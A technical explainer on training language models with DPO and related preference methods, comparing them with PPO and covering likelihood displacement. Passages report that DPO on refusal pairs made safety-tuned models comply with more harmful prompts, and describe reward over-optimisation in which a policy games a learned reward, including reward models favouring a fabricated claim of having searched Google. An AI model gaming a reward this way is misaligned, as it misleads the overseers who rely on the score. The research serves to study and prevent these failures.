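1. Start from a fine-tuned model, ideally the one that wrote the answers in the dataset. If another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model gives such answers a reasonable probability.
2. Run the reference model over the dataset once and store its log-probabilities, two numbers per pair. The reference model never changes, so training can reuse these numbers. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory compared with keeping both models loaded. Developers who train only an adapter can instead switch it off to recover the reference model.
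3. Choose beta. A common starting point is 0.1, the value used for Zephyr, although Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries. The best value depends on the model and the data, so it is worth trying several.
4. Set a small learning rate. Zephyr and Tülu 2 used a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of Zephyr's rate for SFT. For Zephyr, the rate rose over the first 10% of steps and then fell steadily, with 32 pairs per batch.
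5. Choose the number of passes over the data, usually between one and three. After one pass, Zephyr ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet its chat scores were best after three. When the SFT stage had lasted more than one pass, however, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The loss should start at 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start. Any other value suggests a bug, such as a mismatch between the stored log-probabilities and the model in training. The margin should then grow on both the training pairs and held-out pairs. Developers should plot the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, because the margin can grow while both fall. Developers can't tell from these figures what the model now writes, so they also need to sample answers at intervals, measure their length, and have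 people or an AI judge compare them with the starting model's.

### What the main variants fix

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO, most of them small edits to the loss. The best-known ones each address a specific fault.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) deals with overfitting to near-certain preferences. If every labeller prefers the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so beta no longer limits how far the policy moves. This is common in practice, because a pair with only one label looks unanimous. IPO instead sets a target for the gap and penalises any distance from it:

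loss = ( gap − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1 the target is 5. In the worked example the gap had reached 9, so IPO would narrow it while DPO would widen it further. Conservative DPO has a similar effect to IPO because it assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, so training does not push the margin higher.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) addresses length and the cost of the reference model. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can contribute a large gap simply because it has more tokens. SimPO uses the average per token, drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set amount, γ:

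loss = −ln σ( β × (average for y_w − average for y_l) − γ )

Suppose the preferred answer in the worked example has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 35. Their totals of −40 and −35 become averages of −0.8 and −1.0 per token, so the preferred answer now has the higher score. Because differences between averages are much smaller than differences between totals, SimPO needs a much larger beta than DPO.

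Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the need for a separate SFT stage. It adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer:

loss = SFT loss − λ ln σ( ln[ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] )

The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the preferred answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 50%, their odds are 0.25 and 1, and the penalty is 1.61 times λ. ORPO has no reference model either, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the SFT part of the loss is enough to keep the model from collapsing. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which studies how to teach models new facts, leaves ORPO and SimPO out of its comparison because they have no reference model to protect the knowledge a model already has.

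Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on unpaired data that DPO cannot use, such as the thumbs up or thumbs down that many products collect on a single answer. Each answer has its own loss, which depends on whether it is labelled desirable or undesirable (*GPO*, 2025). The method draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the usual implementation treats part of the formula as fixed when it computes gradients, so training may not converge to the minimum of the stated loss.

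DPO pushes two answers apart even when both were good or both were bad, because a choice between them doesn't show how good either one is. Viano and colleagues address this with RDPO, which uses ratings as well as choices and requires a larger margin when the ratings are further apart. In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models, ahead of DPO, IPO and SimPO. Those three methods didn't use the ratings, so better data may explain the gain as much as a better loss.

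### How much the choice of loss matters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the largest controlled comparison, found that the choice of DPO variant matters very little, and it recommends plain DPO. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants, five times each with different random seeds. In its main comparison, methods that keep a reference model were within 1.2 percentage points of each other at this size, and within 0.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters. Overall, the study estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the broader type of training and about 50 for model size.

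A developer has more to gain or lose by choosing a method without a reference model than by switching from DPO to IPO. Among the methods without one, ORPO ranked first of the 20 variants, AlphaPO ranked 19th and SimPO ranked last.

*Style-Debiased DPO* compared four existing losses with the same data, learning rate and random seed. The scores are for the best point in training and for the end:

| Method | Best | Final |
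|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| KTO | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| IPO | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| SamPO, which corrects for length | 57.3 | 57.3 |

The best scores of DPO, KTO and IPO were almost identical, but IPO then deteriorated badly, and by the end only 55% of its answers were in a readable format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes IPO as more stable than DPO and therefore recommends it for noisy labels and for training over several passes. This result suggests the opposite, although it comes from a single run on one task. It also suggests that when to stop training can matter more than the choice of loss.

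A new method can appear better than DPO partly because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that SimPO and KTO each have an additional setting. Researchers who try many values for it have more chances of finding a good result.

Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The study of 20 variants did not vary the data, but other results give a rough idea of its effect. When Curci and colleagues took all the answers in a DPO dataset from a single pair of models, scores fell by about 5 points. That is several times the usual difference between loss functions, though it was measured on different models and benchmarks. The starting model matters even more. With the same DPO data and settings, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 17 points higher on general knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter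 version, and nearly all of that lead existed before DPO.

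## When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. In the previous section's worked example, with β at 0.1, suppose training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −42 and the rejected one's from −35 to −45. The margin is then 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.37, but the preferred answer is about a seventh as likely as before. Raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected one's by 6 would have given the same loss.

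This likelihood displacement is common. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the preferred answer's log-probability can drift down.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. The loss doesn't limit those other answers, which appear in no pair. A single long answer has almost no probability to begin with (e^−35 is less than one in a quadrillion), so the effect on users comes from the many similar answers that become less likely along with it.

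Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the shift to the way a model scores tokens. With answers of one token each, it works like this:

1. The model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, and a token's score is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and summed. A higher score means a higher probability.
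2. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected token's, so the direction of the move is the difference between the two lists.
3. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with what the preferred token means.
4. Every token whose list points in that direction gains, whether or not it appears in the data.

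Suppose each list has two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how well it works as a plain reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference, "No" minus "Never", is (−1, 1), which points away from negation. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2.

| Token | Before | After |
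|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 85% | 69% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 10% | 1% |
| "Yes" (in no pair) | 5% | 30% |

"No" now leads "Never" by far more than before, so the loss has fallen, but the model outputs "Yes" six times as often. In real training, the tokens' own lists also change, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. That probability falls overall only when the effect of the overlap is stronger than this push.

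Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt asked the model whether it would make a given statement, and the reply was a single word. In each run, they trained a model with DPO for 100 steps on one such prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall | Words with an unwanted meaning that gained |
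|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | none |
| | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | none |
| | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |
| | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When no unwanted word gained probability, other spellings of the preferred word did, such as "yes" in lower case. The reversals were also brief. In Olmo, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points after five steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never", but by step 25 most of the probability was on a lower-case "no". In Gemma, "No" finished well above its starting probability. The experiments still rule out several explanations that other researchers proposed, including too small a model, too many training examples and long answers. Displacement also occurred in base models without supervised fine-tuning, and with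 IPO in place of DPO.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

In longer answers, the overlap between hidden embeddings at every position also matters. Suppose the preferred answer is "The train leaves at seven and reaches Leeds by noon" and the rejected one has "nine" in place of "seven". The words before the difference have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss. The words after it are the same and follow text that differs by only one word, so the model's hidden embeddings for them are probably very similar. Lowering the probability of "and reaches Leeds by noon" after "nine" therefore tends to lower it after "seven" too.

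In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance (few changes needed to turn one answer into the other) led to displacement. Correcting a worked maths solution often produces such a pair. Razin and colleagues note that several groups saw DPO lower scores on maths and reasoning tests, where almost any displacement does harm because only a few answers are correct.

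Edit distance turned out to be a poor guide on general data, so Razin and colleagues derived a measure from the model itself, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred answer to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

If H₊ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H₋ of (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with H₋ of (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. Scoring a dataset takes one pass of the model over it, with no training.

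To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models, the higher a group's score, the more displacement it showed. The preferred answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring group and more likely in the lowest. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

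### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each of about 370 unsafe prompts, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

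| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers had the same effect.

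Removing similar pairs reversed the result. The researchers used a version of CHES that averages the embeddings instead of adding them, because the original score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. The rate also rose when they kept up to 15%, but it fell again when they kept more.

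The experiment was more extreme than a typical DPO run. Its learning rate was ten times Zephyr's, the highest at which training stayed stable, and its only goal was refusal. But the data came from a standard method, in which a model samples its own answers and a judge ranks them. With this method, a model that is already fairly safe will often produce two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way DPO moves probability. When training pushes a token down, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the others gains most. The table shows the effect of one step of the same size on two invented distributions.

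| Token | Rejected token is rare | Rejected token is common |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% → 89% | 50% → 69% |
| Next | 15% → 9% | 15% → 15% |
| Next | 4.9% → 2.6% | 5% → 4% |
| Rejected | 0.1% → 0.02% | 30% → 12% |

In the middle column, the rejected token could lose at most 0.1 points, yet the most likely token gained 9, nearly all of it from tokens that training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when another model wrote it.

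Researchers ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models and tracked many kinds of answers, including rephrasings of both answers in each pair. All of these answers became less likely. But when they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting more probability on the tokens it was already most likely to write, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

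Squeezing only partly explains why the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and each answer is one token, the preferred token cannot lose probability, because the upward push on it cancels the squeeze. The explanation must therefore include the overlap between embeddings. In long answers, the two pushes act on different text and may not cancel, so squeezing and embedding overlap probably both contribute.

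### Remedies

The most direct remedy adds a supervised term to the loss, −λ ln π(y_w | x), which grows when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the opening example, DPO's loss fell by 0.32 while the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 2, so any λ above 0.16 would make the total loss rise. Pal and colleagues' version, DPO-Positive, gives the preferred answer extra weight only when its probability is below its starting value. With an extra weight of 5, the margin in the example becomes 0.1 × (6 × −2 + 10) = −0.2, and the loss rises to 0.80.

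In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate more. However, the filter discarded at least 85% of the pairs, and Razin and colleagues have not shown that it helps a general assistant. They also trained on pairs in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance. They saw no displacement, although they used a lower learning rate. For safety data, a developer could therefore start by dropping pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply.

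On-policy pairs reduce squeezing, because the model is fairly likely to write the rejected answer. But they don't reliably prevent displacement. The refusal data were on-policy, and two answers sampled from the same model are often similar. On-policy data help most when the two answers differ in the quality that training is meant to change.

Ren and Sutherland included the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning along with the preferred ones, to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO began. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO its answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, respectively.

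Newer methods change how strongly each pair or token pushes on the model:

- Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, compute each update at a slightly shifted set of parameters, where the loss is worse. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, this raised the preferred answers' probability and stopped the most likely answers from gaining. It nearly doubles the cost of training, but a version that shifts only the output layer costs almost nothing extra and also improved DPO's results.
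- Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, adjust beta after each batch to stop the weight on the pairs from fading as the margin grows. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, rose from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7%. The loss still depends only on the gap, so nothing in it prevents both answers from falling.
- Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, give each token position its own loss. A huge drop at one token can then no longer satisfy the whole comparison, but each position's loss is still based on a difference.
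- *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that softens the push on the rejected answer, which markedly reduces squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports this approach, since it traces squeezing in models that handle images and text to an oversized push from rejected answers that were already easy to tell apart.

Of the 2026 methods, Luo and colleagues' has the most direct evidence, because they measured the preferred answer's probability as well as benchmark scores.

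### When a fall is harmless

Zephyr and Tülu 2 improved with plain DPO, and Razin and colleagues take such successes as a sign that displacement is often harmless in general chat. A question about travel has thousands of good answers, and training can shift probability from the one in the dataset to better ones. The preferred answer may also be poor, like the idle question about the new dog and cat, which was preferred only because the alternative was dangerous advice.

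Some drops in the preferred answer's probability would occur even with perfect training. In the earlier example with three possible answers, people prefer B to A, but they prefer C to both. The exact solution of the RLHF objective at a β of 0.5 therefore lowers B's probability from 30% to 27%. A developer who logged only the probabilities of A and B would see displacement even though the policy is ideal.

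*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites a general argument for why DPO can make preferred answers less likely. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the question about France, where training swapped the 80% and 20% shares of the two answers, the average change is −0.83, although the policy improved. If supervised fine-tuning has made the reference model write answers much like the preferred ones, the average log-probability of the preferred answers should fall as soon as the policy moves. The cited work concludes that DPO inevitably lowers this average, which is too strong, since the preferred answers in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups became more likely.

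### What to log and when to stop

A falling loss and a growing margin cannot distinguish a harmless fall from a harmful one. Developers need four other measurements:

1. Before training, the share of pairs in which both answers do the same thing, such as refuse, or the CHES score of each pair.
2. During training, the separate log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, as in any DPO run, and the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has fallen.
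3. The log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answers, which shows squeezing.
4. At each checkpoint, sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts, scored for the behaviour the pairs are meant to teach.

| Preferred answers | Most likely tokens | Sampled answers | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise or hold steady | Rise slowly | Improve | Continue |
| Fall | Rise slowly | Improve | Continue, since the fall is probably harmless |
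| Fall | Rise quickly | Repeat phrases or stop improving | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then lower the learning rate or add a supervised term |
| Fall | Any | Show the target behaviour less often | Stop, and remove similar pairs before restarting |

The last pattern appeared in the refusal experiment. With 200 test prompts and a refusal rate near 75%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3 points, so a 10-point drop between checkpoints is enough reason to stop the run.

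## Choosing between reinforcement learning and DPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning uses answers the policy generates during training. Reinforcement learning takes more compute and is harder to run, but it trains on the policy's current mistakes, including ones that don't appear in the fixed set. In the main controlled comparisons, reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better on general chat and much better on code.

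### Memory, cost and stability

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them. Training a model with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and value models need 112 gigabytes each, and the reward and reference models need 14 gigabytes each. The total is 252 gigabytes, not counting the memory for processing text. GRPO has no value model, so it needs 140 gigabytes. DPO with stored reference log-probabilities needs only the 112 gigabytes for the policy.

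PPO also has to generate its answers one token at a time, which is usually the slow part of training, but it can train on prompts that have no labelled answers.

PPO is easy to get wrong, and a poor setup can leave the model worse than before training. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama 34B on programming problems, with a reward for passing all the tests. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts. Plain PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a common range brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

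DPO has fewer settings than reinforcement learning, but it depends more on how closely the answers in the preference data resemble the model's own. On a safety dataset, DPO from a general instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step.

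### How large the difference is

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, using PPO and DPO. In GPT-4's evaluation, PPO's answer won 42% of the time, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was much wider on code. The table shows the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. On CodeContests, 10 of every 1,000 programs it generated could be submitted.

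| Test | SFT | DPO on stored programs | DPO on fresh samples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition level | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one pass of DPO on stored programs, the model wrote meaningless code, which looks like a severe case of likelihood displacement. More careful settings might have avoided a score of zero. But DPO on fresh samples also scored below SFT, even though the tests labelled its pairs almost perfectly. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT.

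Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the data and the reward model. They started every run from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| What they varied | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data (14 datasets, all with DPO) | From 51.5 with the worst to 61.0 with the best |
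| Algorithm (PPO in place of DPO, on five datasets) | +0.1 to +1.2, with a mean of +0.7 |
| Size of the reward model (70 billion parameters in place of 13 billion) | +0.6 |
| Prompts for PPO (more maths and code) | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The choice of data therefore mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Prompts did matter when the goal was narrow. With the larger reward model and prompts from the training set of a school maths test, PPO raised the score on that test from 46% to 62%.

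### Why fresh answers help

Reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO on preference data is a little surprising, because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO. The new answers the model generates during training add no human judgements.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested five explanations for that gap. Its main comparison used the IPO loss throughout, with answers from either a stored dataset (offline) or the policy being trained (online). An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges, and most policies had 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

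| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save its answers, shuffle them and train offline on them | The gap remained on three of the four datasets |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Check how well each policy ranks the stored pairs | Offline policies ranked them better but wrote worse answers |
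| The loss compares two answers | Fine-tune on the winning answer instead | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Training on the saved answers in their original order reproduced the online run. Light shuffling did little harm, but full shuffling hurt performance. The policy seems to learn most from answers it is currently likely to write. For offline training, the most effective change was to take at least one answer in each pair from the starting model.

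Fresh sampling also exposes faults that stored pairs miss. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reference model produces answers A and B with 50% probability each and never produces C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, even if C's probability has risen to 90%. In PPO, the KL penalty would lower the reward for C as soon as the policy generated it.

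Fresh samples matter more when good answers are rare. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used answer length as a known reward. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, but made almost no difference when it favoured answers of average length. This fits the results above, since a chat model often writes a fairly good reply but seldom solves a competition problem.

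All four comparisons date from 2024, and none of the trained policies in the results above had more than 34 billion parameters. The gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

### Why training on its own samples changes a model less elsewhere

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. If it trains on its own correct samples, C disappears and A and B keep their proportions, at 62.5% and 37.5%. The KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If it instead trains on a dataset where the answer is always B, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model.

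Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the policy closest to that model among all policies that are always correct. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such policy the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them as it improved on the new task. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, which accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, quotes 0.96, but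 that figure comes from a small image classifier that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. In that toy task, the researchers could also work out which correct labels lay closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so distance from the starting model mattered more than the algorithm.

One of their tests included SimPO, a method close to DPO. On the science questions, they compared four methods: GRPO, fine-tuning on the policy's own fresh correct answers, ordinary SFT, and SimPO with stored correct and incorrect answers. Models trained with the two methods that used fresh samples forgot little. SimPO behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong answers did not protect the model from forgetting. DPO might do better than SimPO because it uses a reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

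In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. SFT on correct answers that the model had sampled once, before training, still caused forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

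Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and reinforcement learning with simple bell curves, and found that which method forgot more depended on whether the policy had separate curves for old and new behaviour. With a single curve that had to move from old behaviour to new, SFT forgot slightly less. This matches a common argument that SFT should forget less because it penalises a model for missing any answer in its data, which keeps probability spread widely, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a few good answers. With separate curves, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost untouched, while SFT took probability from the old one. A language model that handles many kinds of request is probably more like the second case.

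Both papers used tasks with checkable answers, not preference data. The scores from Ivison and colleagues are some indirect evidence about preference data. Averaged over five datasets, DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4. Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, and this gap accounts for PPO's whole advantage on safety. InstructGPT's PPO stage, however, lowered reading comprehension scores despite fresh samples and a KL penalty. Sampling from the policy limits unnecessary movement away from the starting model, but a learned reward can still be higher for answers far from that model's.

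### Rounds of DPO and best-of-n fine-tuning

A developer can get some of the benefit of fresh samples without running PPO. One option is to repeat DPO in rounds:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or AI judge picks a better and a worse one.
3. DPO trains on these pairs, with the current model as the reference.
4. The resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

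The reward model and the policy never have to be in memory together. When Xu and colleagues used DPO with fresh samples on the safety data, the share of safe answers reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, ordinary DPO scored 0.611 under an independent reward model, DPO on fresh samples 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so fresh samples closed more than half of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO.

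The other option is to fine-tune on the best of n samples. This avoids likelihood displacement, because the loss only raises the probability of the chosen answers. How well it works depends on the reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised Tülu 2's average on long-form benchmarks by 10.3 points before any further training, compared with 5.8 points for a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Fine-tuning is then meant to make the model write such answers at the first attempt. As the model changes, the samples no longer reflect what it would write. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments, two updates on each batch of samples worked better than one, but many more made the results worse.

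Meta combined the two options for Llama 3 and, according to Lambert and Timbers, used no online reinforcement learning.

### What recent models use

DPO is still common in open models, usually as one of several training stages. Lambert lists four examples from 2025. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 use DPO on worked reasoning after SFT, and Olmo 3 then adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combines DPO with a second loss, binary classifier optimisation, in a single offline stage. A reward model that writes out its judgements scores the answers used in this stage. Liquid AI's LFM2 uses length-normalised DPO on partly fresh samples, before a final stage with verifiable rewards.

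DPO is much less visible in the largest models. In Lambert and Timbers' June 2026 survey, GLM-5 follows SFT with three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use. Kimi K2.5 follows SFT with reinforcement learning on text and images together, and DeepSeek V4 merges more than ten specialist models. The survey lists no DPO stage for any of them, although its summaries are short and could omit one used to train a specialist model. Companies that keep their recipes secret may train their models differently.

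Lambert thinks DPO produces a good, solid model but not the best one. In his view, it suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models, while most large labs have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Lambert has worked on such models himself, but the 2024 comparisons only partly support his view, because the average gap on general benchmarks was under a point.

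### Choosing by budget, data and goal

| Budget | Data | Goal | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Public pairs written by other models | Better tone and format | SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO |
| Small | Pairs sampled from the starting model | Better chat answers | DPO, with tests for lost abilities |
| Medium | Many prompts and an AI judge or reward model | Chat quality or safety beyond what stored pairs give | Two or more rounds of DPO on fresh samples |
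| Medium | Many prompts and a strong reward model | Improvement with little risk of displacement | Best-of-n fine-tuning, with new samples each round |
| Large, with engineers to tune it | Good preference data and many unlabelled prompts | The highest general quality | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| Medium or large | Problems with tests or known answers | Maths, code or agentic tasks | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

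## When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Both RLHF and DPO can train a model past the point where its answers are best. This over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Over-optimisation can happen even when the reward model has not overfitted. A reward model overfits when it predicts the comparisons it trained on better than new comparisons of the same kind, which a held-out test set reveals. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training data, where none exceeded 300 words. A reward model that scores answers by length alone would then predict held-out comparisons well. But the policy can learn to write 2,000-word answers, which no labeller has judged, and earn a high score for each.

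Anthropic's 2022 reward models failed in a similar way on answers unlike their training data. Bai and colleagues had them score two human-written replies. One admitted to not knowing the answer, while the other claimed to have searched Google and explained US presidential elections fluently but with subtle errors. The reward models strongly favoured the second.

### A large model in place of human judges

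Measuring over-optimisation with people takes a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human judgement:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the large "gold" model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were for testing.
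2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling. The gold model then scored the results.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and quality measured as the gain over that policy, they are:

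best-of-n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward model erode it. (These are alpha and beta in the paper, but this beta is not the KL weight.) The table uses invented values for reinforcement learning, a = 1 and b = 0.4, and assumes that the learned score grows in proportion to d, as it roughly did at larger divergences.

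| KL divergence | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

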